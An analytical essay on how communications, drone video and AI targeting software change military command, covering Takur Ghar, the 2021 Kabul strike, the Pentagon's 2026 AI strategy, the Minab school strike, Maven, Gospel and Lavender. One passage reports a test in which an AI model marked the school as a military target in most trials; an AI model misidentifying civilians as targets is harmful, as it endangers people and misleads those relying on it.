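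Better communications have strained the delegation of decisions to field commanders for more than 150 years. Singer (2009) writes in *Tactical Generals* that generals in England used the new telegraph to send daily plans to the front in the Crimean War. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that one Prussian general complained of a "telegraph wire attached to his back", and that many American company commanders in the Second World War went on patrol with their platoons to escape their superiors' demands on the radio. During the Mayaguez rescue attempt in 1975, the commander on the scene received so much advice from Washington that he switched his radios off. These stories all come from people who resented the interference, and cases in which an order from above prevented a mistake may be retold less often.

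### Generals who can watch

Commanders who had only a telegraph or radio couldn't see the fight. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, argued in 2009 that drones had changed this and produced what he called "tactical generals". He met a four-star general who had spent two hours watching Predator video of armed men entering and leaving a compound. The general ordered a strike and chose the size of the bomb himself.

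Singer objects that the general was doing work a junior officer could have done while putting aside strategic questions that no captain could take over. He doesn't claim that the general chose wrongly. The general replied that he would have to answer for any civilian deaths and wanted to be certain. He also watched patiently for two hours, so he was not acting in haste.

Other interventions are harder to defend. A battalion commander in Iraq told Singer that four generals had instructed him where to place his units during one battle. A Marine officer in Afghanistan received three conflicting orders: to seize a town 50 miles away, to seize only the road outside it, and to go no further than five miles from his base. He seized the town. Dan Kuehl, a retired Air Force officer, described the temptation to intervene from afar to Armed Forces Journal as a "5,000-mile-long screwdriver". Control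 from above can also cause delays. An Air Force officer recalled that information that could have saved lives sat in someone's email queue for six hours.

Singer's clearest example of pressure to hurry comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when General Tommy Franks followed American and Iraqi units on a large electronic map. It showed no Iraqi units near several American ones, so Franks concluded that those American units were idle and reportedly berated the commander of his land forces. In fact, they were in one of the hardest fights of the invasion, against bands of irregular fighters too small to have their own symbols on the map.

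Supervising people through a screen is difficult even for a calm supervisor. Cummings and colleagues point out that work with automated systems consists mostly of thinking and pressing buttons, so a supervisor can't easily see whether an operator is doing it well. A remote supervisor has only voice links, data and a flat picture. He may have to combine information from several operators, and so have more to absorb than any one of them does. If results get worse, he may not know whether a person or a program is at fault.

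Cummings and colleagues take their example from Australian air traffic control. On 29 October 1998, two Boeing 737s were on course to conflict at 37,000 feet. A controller and a supervisor both noticed this 90 minutes in advance and marked it for later action. Traffic then increased and a third controller came to help, but all of them overlooked the conflict until one of the aircraft alerted them. This is a single incident, and the paper offers no experiment on remote supervisors.

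A supervisor who notices a problem can make it worse by pointing it out, because an overloaded operator then has another message to deal with. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the supervisor might instead move tasks to other people, enlarge the team or relax the deadline. Often only a superior can relax the deadline.

A watching superior may also make people more careful. Linda Skitka and two colleagues found that participants in a flight simulation made fewer automation-bias errors when they had to justify their strategies and results. But those participants had to answer for the quality of their decisions, and an officer who expects to answer for a delay has a different incentive.

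### How sure an officer has to be

Suppose that a duty officer receives a report of a threat and must either act on it or ignore it. Let p be the probability that the report is true. Acting on a false report costs C, and ignoring a true one costs L. On average, acting costs (1 − p)C and ignoring the report costs pL, so acting pays when:

$$pL > (1-p)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

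This is the rule that applied to the Patriot crews, with costs of any kind in place of deaths.

| Cost of ignoring a true report (L) | Acting pays when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| A quarter of C | 80% |
| Equal to C | 50% |
| Twice C | 33% |
| Four times C | 20% |
| Nine times C | 10% |

Suppose the report concerns a weapons cargo on a ship, and that boarding an innocent ship and missing a real cargo would each do 10 units of harm. The officer should then board only if the report is more than 50 per cent likely to be true. It is 30 per cent likely, so he should leave the ship alone. Then a general calls and makes it clear that anyone who lets a weapons cargo through will lose his post. The officer now treats a missed cargo as if it did 40 units of harm, which lowers his threshold to 20 per cent. He sends the boarding party, although the report is still only 30 per cent likely to be true.

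On average, ignoring ten such reports would cause losses of 30, because three would be true. Acting on all ten would cause losses of 70, because seven would be false, so the general has more than doubled the expected losses without adding any evidence.

But the general may have called because he knew something about the stakes. If the missing cargo would let a hostile state complete a bomb, the actual harm from ignoring a true report might well be 40. Ignoring all ten reports would then do 120 in harm, and the officer would be right to act. The two calls may sound much the same to the officer unless the general explains why the cargo matters.

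Higher stakes can also be a reason to check more. Suppose a quick inspection would settle the question for certain. If either error causes a loss of 10, the officer's best choice without an inspection has an average loss of 3, so the inspection is worth at most 3. If the loss from a missed cargo rises to 40, his best choice without an inspection is to board, with an average loss of 7, and the inspection is worth up to 7. A superior who is afraid of missing something should therefore be willing to give up more for an inspection, unless the delay would let the cargo get away.

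Fear can make officers less willing to strike as well as more willing. A headquarters that has recently killed civilians may treat a wrong strike as four times as bad as a missed target, which raises the confidence it requires before striking to 80 per cent. After an attack that somebody failed to prevent, officers probably worry more about missing the next one. Standing requirements to act quickly, or fear that the enemy will strike first, can lower the required confidence even when no superior calls to press for action.

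Superiors can also affect the estimate of p. If a general has already announced that the ship is carrying weapons, confirmation bias may lead his analysts to read an ambiguous cargo list as proof. To correct this, someone outside the group has to review the evidence again, whereas the remedy for a distorted threshold is to state openly how bad each mistake would be.

### Takur Ghar, 2002

In March 2002, American and Afghan forces attacked Taliban and al-Qaeda fighters in Afghanistan's Shah-i-Kot valley in Operation Anaconda. Seven Americans died on Takur Ghar, a mountain above the valley. *Pitfalls of Technology* (Milani, 2003) reconstructs the battle there. Andrew Milani, the Army officer who had compiled the inquiry into the battle, wrote the study later at the Army War College. It is not an official history, but he had the logs and video and had interviewed most of the participants.

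A team of Navy SEALs planned to land below the mountain and climb for about four hours to an observation post near the top. Delays left them too little darkness for the climb, so the team leader radioed his parent headquarters and asked to postpone the mission by a day. The headquarters neither approved nor refused, but reminded him how important the post was to the whole operation. He then asked the helicopter crew to put the team down closer, and they chose the summit. Satellite images and a gunship's sensors had shown no enemy there. Al-Qaeda fighters hit the helicopter as it landed, and one of the SEALs, Neil Roberts, fell out as it pulled away.

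Milani attributes the choice of the summit to the team's great confidence in the sensors and mentions the headquarters' reminder in only one sentence. The reminder is the closest thing in his account to pressure from higher command, and it came over the radio before there was any drone video of the mountain.

The officer in charge of the reconnaissance teams was in a vehicle within sight of Takur Ghar. He knew that Roberts was the only American on the summit, and he had working radios and a rescue plan. His superior nevertheless moved control of the rescue to Oman, over a thousand miles away, primarily because the staff there had the Predator feed. The first live picture of the summit came almost an hour and a half after Roberts fell, when he was already dead or dying.

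The staff in Oman depended on notoriously unreliable satellite radios. When they sent a force of Rangers to help, they told it to land away from the summit. The lead helicopter's crew either misunderstood this instruction or never received it, and landed where the enemy had already hit two helicopters. Four men died during the landing or moments after it, as the staff watched on the Predator feed, and a fifth died later of his wounds.

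Milani believes that the officer near the mountain would have insisted on another landing place and could have told the crew directly over a more reliable radio. The superior who took control from him later conceded that he probably should not have done so. The transfer of control is most strongly linked to the deaths of the five men who came with the Rangers. It does not account for all seven deaths, because Roberts fell before it happened, and the SEALs and pilots themselves planned the second landing, in which Technical Sergeant John Chapman was shot.

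The people watching the feed also misread it. The Predator was more than a mile above the summit, and Milani compares its infrared picture to 20/200 eyesight, which means seeing at 20 feet what a person with normal sight can see at 200. Viewers saw a lone figure attack the bunkers and took him for Roberts, but he was an enemy soldier wearing trousers from Roberts's rucksack. The mistake lasted almost a month, and an officer repeated it in good faith at Roberts's memorial service.

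Someone in a bunker had been shooting at that soldier, and Milani could not establish who. One possibility was that Chapman, whom the SEALs had believed dead, was still fighting. In 2015, after the Air Force reviewed the video, Milani asked the War College to attach to his study an addendum on this question. Chapman received a posthumous Medal of Honor in 2018, and according to the citation he kept fighting despite mortal wounds. If investigators needed years to interpret the video, the staff in Oman had little chance of doing so in minutes.

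Interference also came from further away. Major General Franklin Hagenbeck, who commanded the American ground forces, recalled that officers from Tampa to the Pentagon watched the video and called his staff to make suggestions or to ask questions for their own generals' morning briefings. According to the defence newsletter Inside the Pentagon, an Army analyst criticised Franks for running the war from Tampa, 7,000 miles away, and relying on video conferences. The analyst acknowledged that Franks was under pressure to keep troop numbers in Afghanistan low.

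Anaconda is therefore good evidence that video tempts senior officers to take over or join in, but much weaker evidence that they pressed anyone to act on a doubtful report.

### The Kabul strike of 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine members of his family, including seven children. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the city's airport had killed at least 182 people, 13 of them American service members, according to Common Dreams, a news site.

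Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, reports that officials had intelligence that another attack was coming and that it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts then saw Ahmadi's white Corolla stop at what they believed was an Islamic State compound. Drones followed him for about eight hours as he drove around the city, and analysts came to suspect that he was carrying explosives. His employer later explained that the containers in the car held water.

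Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, investigated the strike. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, reports that he found no wrongdoing or negligence but did find confirmation bias, communication breakdowns and errors in execution. Central Command also began an investigation, which the military never completed. JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says the newspaper obtained 66 redacted pages of it through a lawsuit.

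CIVIC's summary of Said's findings does not include a finding that a superior pressed the staff to strike. The day before the strike, President Biden had said publicly that another attack was highly likely within 24 to 36 hours and that he had told commanders to put the protection of their troops first. This surely made everyone more afraid of missing a bomber. But Biden attributed the warning to his commanders, so the fear had passed up the chain of command before it came back down. The public evidence supports shared urgency much better than pressure from above, but it can't rule out such pressure, given the redactions and the unfinished investigation.

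The National Interest's *Pentagon Releases Video of Kabul Air Strike That Killed Ten Civilians* (2022) attributes the strike to "rushed decision-making" as well as confirmation bias. The final decision to fire may have been hurried, but it followed eight hours of surveillance. As at Uruzgan, the extra time seems to have given people more chances to confirm what they already believed.

The decision rule helps show why the estimate of p mattered so much. If a second bombing would have killed about 180 people and a mistaken strike would kill 10, the threshold is 10 in 190, or about 5 per cent, which is already low without pressure from superiors. But white Corollas are very common in Kabul. Suppose there were 5,000 and one carried a bomb. Suppose also that the bomber was certain to stop at an address the analysts found suspicious, and that one in a hundred of the other drivers did too. About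 51 cars would then fit the description, and the chance that any given one carried the bomb would be about 2 per cent, below the threshold.

By that calculation, even a rule that accepted 18 mistaken strikes for each bombing prevented would not have justified firing. The analysts had more evidence than one stop, but if their first suspicion shaped how they interpreted each later errand, those errands added much less evidence than they seemed to. The law of war also requires forces to do everything feasible to verify a target, so a commander may not decide to fire simply by comparing expected deaths.

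### Kennedy's quarantine and the case for control from the top

In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, close control by political leaders held the armed forces back. President Kennedy had ordered a naval quarantine to stop Soviet weapons from reaching Cuba. The US Navy knew how to run a blockade, but Kennedy and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made decisions about individual ships from Washington. On 25 October they let the Soviet tanker Bucharest through after the Navy had hailed it. They chose the Marucla for the first boarding, which took place the next day. It was a Lebanese-registered freighter on charter to the Soviet Union and was unlikely to be carrying weapons.

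A destroyer captain could reasonably have seen the Bucharest's passage as a gap in the quarantine line. He was better able than Kennedy to identify the ship, but Kennedy knew far more about the possible consequences of a clash. Kennedy wanted to show that the quarantine was real while giving the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, time to back down without the humiliation of having Americans board a Soviet ship. McNamara questioned the head of the Navy, Admiral George Anderson, about how his ships would stop a Soviet vessel, and Anderson reportedly resented it.

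It is uncertain how much this control achieved. The ships carrying missiles had mostly stopped or turned back before the quarantine took effect, so there were fewer chances for a clash than Washington had feared. The White House also could not control everything. On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, and neither their crews nor Kennedy knew that it carried a nuclear torpedo.

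In the Uruzgan case, headquarters in Kandahar planned to have the vehicles stopped and searched, but the plan never reached the ground commander. If headquarters had intervened more forcefully, it might have prevented the deaths, or at least made it harder for the strike to go ahead.

In the decision rule, the person on the spot can usually judge p better, while the people at the top usually know more about C and L. Kennedy intervened where his knowledge of the costs mattered most, and he had hours to think about each ship. The commander who took over the rescue at Takur Ghar did so because he wrongly thought that video had given his staff the better view of the facts.

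### Whether AI will strengthen mission command or end it

AI could change who has the better view of the facts. Arguments about this predate today's software. In 1996 an American officer predicted that mission command would end with the last company command that wasn't digital. It is still NATO doctrine, though officers have kept complaining about micromanagement.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, argue that AI will strengthen mission command. In their scheme, detailed data flows up from the field, software organises it, and only short, relevant guidance comes back down. They describe a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut who receives a single alert about a suspected armoured column and requests a strike without reading every report. They concede that the same technology could tempt senior leaders to micromanage each tactical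 decision, and they want staffs to design the information flows to prevent this.

This would help with overload, but it could weaken the case for mission command. If headquarters receives the full data and the captain receives only a short extract, headquarters may know more about his surroundings than he does, which is the usual argument for central control. The scheme supports his independence only if he also has information that the software lacks, such as what he can see from his trench, and is free to act on it.

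The article on AI and military decision-making expects AI to support both centralised and decentralised command. A nearly complete picture at headquarters encourages generals to direct every move, while small programs that run on equipment at the front can help a unit make decisions even when it has lost contact. The article cites a French Army observation that centralising digital tools can slow or discourage subordinates' initiative. It recommends that commanders keep adjusting how much they centralise as an operation develops. That is sensible, but a general who wants to intervene can always decide that the situation calls for centralising.

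The risk of attack may discourage some commanders from intervening often. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues in an essay that adversaries find and attack command posts mainly by detecting their radio and network traffic. Officers who constantly send detailed orders therefore make themselves targets, while those who explain their intent and then stop transmitting are more likely to survive. This applies much more to a colonel near the front than to a headquarters in Florida.

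Wilcox and Metcalf are more pessimistic, but about a different kind of interference. They think officers who defer to AI will lose the judgement and mutual trust that mission command depends on, so that machine recommendations replace subordinates' initiative. Hepworth and colleagues instead apply mission command to machines. They think the usual demand for "meaningful human control" implies micromanaging every robot, and would rather people gave capable machines an intent and limits. They acknowledge that several principles of mission command fit machines only in some contexts. A captain can tell his commander that an order no longer makes sense, but it is far from clear that a machine would recognise this.

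No experiment in this work tests whether AI makes superiors intervene more often or whether their interventions help. The Army War College games that Wilcox and Metcalf describe come closest, but they concerned a team's reliance on a machine's first plan rather than superiors overruling subordinates. A direct test could give senior officers either a subordinate's radio reports alone or the same reports with live video and AI summaries. Researchers would count how often the officers overruled the subordinate and how often they were right to do so.

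In 2017 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, recommended that leaders accept a certain degree of failure to limit micromanagement, according to Nextgov (2017). Accepting failure is harder when software records each decision. A captain's mistake used to be known mainly to his company and his immediate superior, but on a shared platform anyone above him with the right permissions could look it up the same afternoon.

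## Speed targets and expectations set too high

Pressure to act quickly can come from a superior who is watching, but also from a schedule written months earlier by someone who had heard how fast a new program works. Suppose a targeting staff needs six hours to prepare a list of targets, and a supplier demonstrates software that does it in ten minutes. The planners of the next operation may then allow half an hour for the list, and the headquarters may move two of its six analysts to other work. If the lists turn out to need careful checking, the staff won't have the time or the analysts to do it, even though nobody told them to check less.

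### What the Pentagon promised

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth sent an AI strategy to the Pentagon's leaders and the combatant commanders. In it, the Department of War (2026) undertakes to become an "AI-first" force and adopts the principle that "speed wins". The strategy sets many deadlines:

| Requirement | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Put the latest commercial AI models into service | 30 days from public release |
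| Appoint someone in each service and combatant command to lead AI integration | 30 days |
| Choose at least three projects in each service, command and agency to follow the seven lead projects | 30 days |
| Justify any refusal to give data to the Pentagon's AI office | 7 days |
| Demonstrate each lead project with its first users | 6 months |

These deadlines are mostly for installing software and sharing data, and none sets how many minutes a targeting officer should spend on a file. They still affect staffs, because the Pentagon will review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Decisions to fund or drop tools will depend mainly on how much people use them and how they affect missions. Measured by use, a headquarters that often bypasses a tool to look at the original evidence could seem slow to adopt it.

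The strategy calls for monthly figures on cycle time, the time a task takes from start to finish, but not for a rate of false identifications. Officials could include one under "mission impact". Hegseth also lists testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon must remove obstacles, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

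There is a good argument for some of this hurry, because newer models often make fewer mistakes, and an officer who has to wait two years for an upgrade works with the worse version in the meantime. But frequent upgrades also make it harder for staff to judge how far to trust a model. If a supplier replaces its model every two months, staff have about two months to learn how each version tends to fail.

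When the Pentagon launched the strategy, it promised "decision superiority", according to a news agency report in Lokmat Times. The phrase, like "decision advantage", means making better decisions than an opponent, and sooner. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said speed would define victory. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted the claim that AI tools could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds.

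### What tests have measured

The speed of decisions is much easier to measure than their quality. The best-known accuracy figures for Maven are from February 2024, when Bloomberg reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time. Maven's software was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent or less in snow. The software has probably improved since then, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published newer results for the same task.

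The corps's comparison of a 20-person targeting cell with one of more than 2,000 is almost as old. It measured how many people the work needed, not how many targets they got wrong.

US Air Force experiments in 2025 came closer to testing both speed and quality. In September of that year, Major General Robert Claude said that software had proposed courses of action in seconds, while people took about 15 minutes, but that not all of the software's proposals were workable. The Air Force later reported much better results from another experiment in the series, in which it judged 97 per cent of the best program's options viable, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced in about 19 minutes. This is the strongest published evidence for the promise that such software will improve decisions. However, the Air Force was assessing its own project, and it compared the best of several programs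 with the human participants overall.

The main evidence of time saved in the war with Iran comes from officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry into the Minab strike. They told Bloomberg that staff used to need hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Their account, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), describes how quickly staff produced a list, but not how long they would have needed to find the mistakes in it. War on the Rocks warns that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves.

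### How saved time turns into more targets

Suppose that an officer spends 50 minutes preparing each target file and 10 minutes checking it, so that she completes eight in an eight-hour shift. New software cuts the preparation to 5 minutes. Her headquarters can use the saved time in several ways:

| | Targets per shift | Checking per target |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 8 | 10 minutes |
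| Same number of targets | 8 | 55 minutes |
| Same amount of checking | 32 | 10 minutes |
| As many targets as possible with a short check | 48 | 5 minutes |

If 2 per cent of the files that pass a ten-minute check are wrong, she approves a wrong target about once every six shifts before the software arrives. Once she handles 32 targets a shift, she approves one about every shift and a half. Because her error rate is unchanged, her commander could truthfully report that the software has quadrupled output with no loss of accuracy, but four times as many strikes hit the wrong place.

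Real staffs have made a similar trade. In the 2024 Bloomberg report, a targeting officer said he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, his average time per target fell from two minutes to 45 seconds. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is one man's account of his own speed, but it shows that the software shortened his review as well as the preparation before it.

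Handling more targets with less checking can be the right choice. If an enemy has 40 launchers ready to fire at a city, a staff that checks eight of them thoroughly and leaves the other 32 alone has done badly. Extra checking is easier to justify when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war. If a single desk had approved all of them during that day, it would have had:

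$$\frac{24 \times 3{,}600}{1{,}000} = 86.4 \text{ seconds per target}$$

War on the Rocks also gives about 86 seconds per target. Twenty desks working in parallel would each have had about 29 minutes per target. That is tolerable for one reviewer, but it assumes no breaks and only one approval per target.

Both figures probably overstate the haste, because armed forces vet many targets long before a war. If twenty officers had worked twelve hours a day for the 30 days before the attack, they could have spent more than seven hours on each target. Nobody has published how many of the 1,000 targets were already on file or how long staff spent on them. The Los Angeles Times reports, however, that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault left less time to finalise targets.

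Early vetting also has a drawback, because places change. If one military site in 200 became a civilian one each year, and nobody updated a list of 1,000 sites for seven years, about 34 of them would no longer be military. Spending ten minutes on a recent satellite image of each site would take one person 167 hours, or twenty people a little over eight hours each. So even a headquarters in a great hurry could recheck the whole list in a day if it had the images and assigned enough people.

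The error rate would have to be extremely low for a day with 1,000 targets to pass without a mistake. If each target has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrong target is about 63 per cent.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killing mostly children.

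Reported death tolls from the school strike differ. In March, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cited Iranian state media's figure of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, or 182 people, while The Philadelphia Inquirer gave at least 175. In September, the Los Angeles Times reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that experts working for the UN counted at least 178 civilians killed in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab. Gulf News also cites Iranian state media for a total of 168 deaths, so some reports give 168 as the number of children killed and others give it as the total.

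The school stood on land that had belonged to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, shows people in front of the school. An American analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

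The Jerusalem Post, citing the New York Times, reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the data that labelled the building a military target. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, also citing the New York Times, reports that targeting officials used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, since imagery from around 2019 should have shown the same walls and pitch. The imagery may have been older than reported, or too coarse, or someone may have looked at it without recognising a school.

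Rechecking the target would probably have helped. The Intercept (2026) quotes a description of the usual practice, which is to corroborate the intelligence and then examine the target, and any civilians near it, as close to real time as possible. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had repeatedly warned that old intelligence needed to be re-verified, and that bypassing these warnings contributed directly to the strike.

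Fewer people were also available to raise concerns about civilian harm. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, which the Los Angeles Times attributes to the cuts and to a decision to keep the teams out of planning. Their review was not mandatory, and it is unclear whether they would have raised questions about the site.

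### What investigators have concluded

By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found the United States responsible. Investigators from outside Central Command submitted their findings to it in April, according to a CNN report published by KEYT. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures going back years. Frankel (2026) reported in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that President Trump said in June he had seen nothing to make him believe the United States was responsible.

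Officials involved in the inquiry described many small failures to Bloomberg: old intelligence, compressed planning, too few civilian-harm specialists and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg's account is detailed, but the officials were anonymous and could share only part of what they knew. Later articles that list the same causes mostly repeat this account. In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the full report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

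In September, the UN experts, a fact-finding mission that reports to the Human Rights Council, went further. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, and judged that its failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". They also concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. This is compatible with the American account, because if the database listed the building as part of the base, planners could aim at it deliberately without knowing that it was a school. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and State Department rejected them. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

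### Why Maven's role is unclear

The Los Angeles Times reports that staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it came out as one of the targets recommended for the first day. Maven may have moved the site up the list because it was falsely labeled as military, or it may have only carried through a selection that people had already made. The same false label could also have put the site on a paper list. To find out what Maven did, outsiders would need to see how the site ranked before and after it entered Maven and who changed its position.

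The evidence for misplaced expectations is stronger. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old information or contradictions in a target's file, according to officials involved in the inquiry. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If staff thought the software checked the age of the intelligence, and Palantir thought staff did, then perhaps nobody checked it. It is unclear why staff expected the software to do this, but people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies.

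A former CIA director said at a conference that he believed a human had made the decision with help from AI in targeting, according to NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026). Even if he is right, software may already have shaped the list that person chose from. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

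Vals, a company that evaluates AI, has since given several models public satellite photographs of the school from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials when the researchers said the images were real and 72 per cent when they said the images came from a video game. No other model marked it as often. Anthropic called the results unacceptable.

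The result is not evidence of what caused the error, since Anthropic released that model almost seven months after the strike. The task was also artificial, because the researchers asked for military targets, which implied that there were some, and the model had no intelligence file to compare with the picture. The published account gives no score for human analysts on the same images. But the photographs did show the wall between the school and the compound, so the test gives some reason to doubt that having a model read fresh images would have been enough to prevent the error.

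### The Gospel and Lavender

Earlier reports about Israeli systems raised many of these questions. The figures are from 2021 to 2024 and may not describe what Israel uses now.

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a targeting system had produced 100 targets a day in Gaza during the war of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year previously. He said the military attacked about half of them, but he gave no error rate.

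The army has said that the Gospel makes recommendations to a human analyst, and that the goal is for the machine's recommendation and the analyst's identification to match completely. The army may want the software to be as good as a careful analyst. But if commanders measure success by agreement, they may see an analyst who often disagrees as the problem.

Most of what is known about Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected militants, comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. He published their accounts in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024 and gave them to the Guardian, which also published them. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The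 army had approved this use after checking a sample by hand and finding the system about 90 per cent accurate. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats Abraham's finding that officers often served as a "rubber stamp" despite the errors.

The army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also doubt that reviews took only seconds. Neither the army nor the officers have released records that would settle the disagreement.

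If the officers' figures are right, 10 per cent of the 37,000 people marked as militants, or 3,700, were marked wrongly. That isn't an estimate of deaths, because the army did not strike everyone on the list. The number also depends on the definition of a militant, since marking a police officer or a former member might be an error under one definition but not another.

The short reviews would have been more a choice than a necessity. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, they take about 6,200 hours, which fifty officers could complete in just over ten twelve-hour shifts. But the extra minutes would help only if the officers looked at new evidence, because an officer who checks only that someone is male can't tell that he is a schoolteacher with the same name as a militant.

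### Predicting missiles and predicting people

Some expectations of AI go beyond speed. Project Grant, one of the lead projects in the Pentagon's strategy, is meant to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This suggests that officials hope to measure, and perhaps predict, how adversaries react to pressure.

An enemy's decisions are harder for software to predict than the weather or where a ballistic missile will land. Gravity and air resistance work the same way on every missile, and engineers can compare thousands of predictions with what happened. Weather forecasters can check a forecast within a day, and a storm doesn't change course because someone predicted it. But an enemy commander who learns that software expects him to attack from the north has a reason to attack from the south. Wars also start rarely, so a program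 has few examples to learn from, and leaders often hide their intentions or haven't made up their minds.

Research on predicting civil wars supports this caution. In 2023, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan re-examined studies in which machine learning had seemed to predict civil wars much better than older statistical methods. They found that the models had been trained with information they shouldn't have had. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better in any important way than decades-old methods.

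Still, AI can predict some conflict. Fighting tends to continue where it is already under way, so a program can forecast next month's violence in such places fairly well. Physical preparations also help with prediction. In early 2022, American intelligence correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, partly because of the troops near the border. Officials could count Russian tanks, but many misjudged how hard the Ukrainians would fight and expected Kyiv to fall within days.

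There are strong reasons to think faster analysis improves precision, but they mostly concern physical questions. Suppose a mobile launcher stops for 20 minutes. If the analysis takes half an hour, rockets fired at the launcher's position may hit an empty field or a farmer who has since parked there. If it takes five minutes, the staff have up to 15 minutes left to look for civilians and choose a smaller warhead. Comparing old and new satellite images of a compound is also a physical task, and software that did it reliably might have caught the error at Minab. But hitting the target more precisely would not have saved the school, because the strike was aimed at it.

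War on the Rocks describes a harder decision. Intelligence officers have found a militant commander who is responsible for many deaths, and a strike on him would be lawful. He is also in secret talks with a faction exploring a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown place. Software might estimate how many civilians are near him and how soon he will go. Its estimate of whether the talks would survive his death would deserve much less trust, because that depends on a few people in a situation with hardly any precedents. Weighing a possible ceasefire against his death is a value judgement rather than a prediction. Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argued in 2022 that this kind of human judgement becomes more important in war as machine predictions become easier to get, because someone still has to decide what the predictions are for.

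## From a tactical mistake to a crisis between states

A rocket crew that mistypes a coordinate at night could hit a neighbouring country's border post. Whether this starts a war depends on the damage, what the neighbour's commanders think was intended, how long they can wait for an explanation, and how they respond. Most mistakes end in a diplomatic protest because somebody has a reason not to escalate.

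### From the act to the reply

Rockets that land in an empty field embarrass the government that fired them, but if they kill twelve guards, the other government has to respond. The neighbour's local commander sees only explosions, which he could take for a blunder, a warning or the start of an invasion. If his intelligence officers told him yesterday that an invasion was likely, he will probably assume the worst, much as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they mistook a climbing airliner for an attacking aircraft.

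An explanation of the rocket fire might change the mind of the commander across the border, but it has to pass from the crew through brigade, corps and joint headquarters to the capital, across to the other capital, and down through as many echelons again. If each of the nine handovers takes 15 minutes, the explanation reaches him after two and a quarter hours, but he may have standing orders to return fire within ten minutes.

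The crew also has to know that it made a mistake. If it reports "target destroyed", its leaders don't know that rockets crossed the border. When the neighbour shells the battery, those leaders take it for an unprovoked attack, and each government believes that the other fired first.

The neighbour may not believe even a prompt apology, since a country that meant to attack could also call its first salvo an accident. The apology will be easier to believe if no second salvo follows and the troops behind the battery stay in their barracks.

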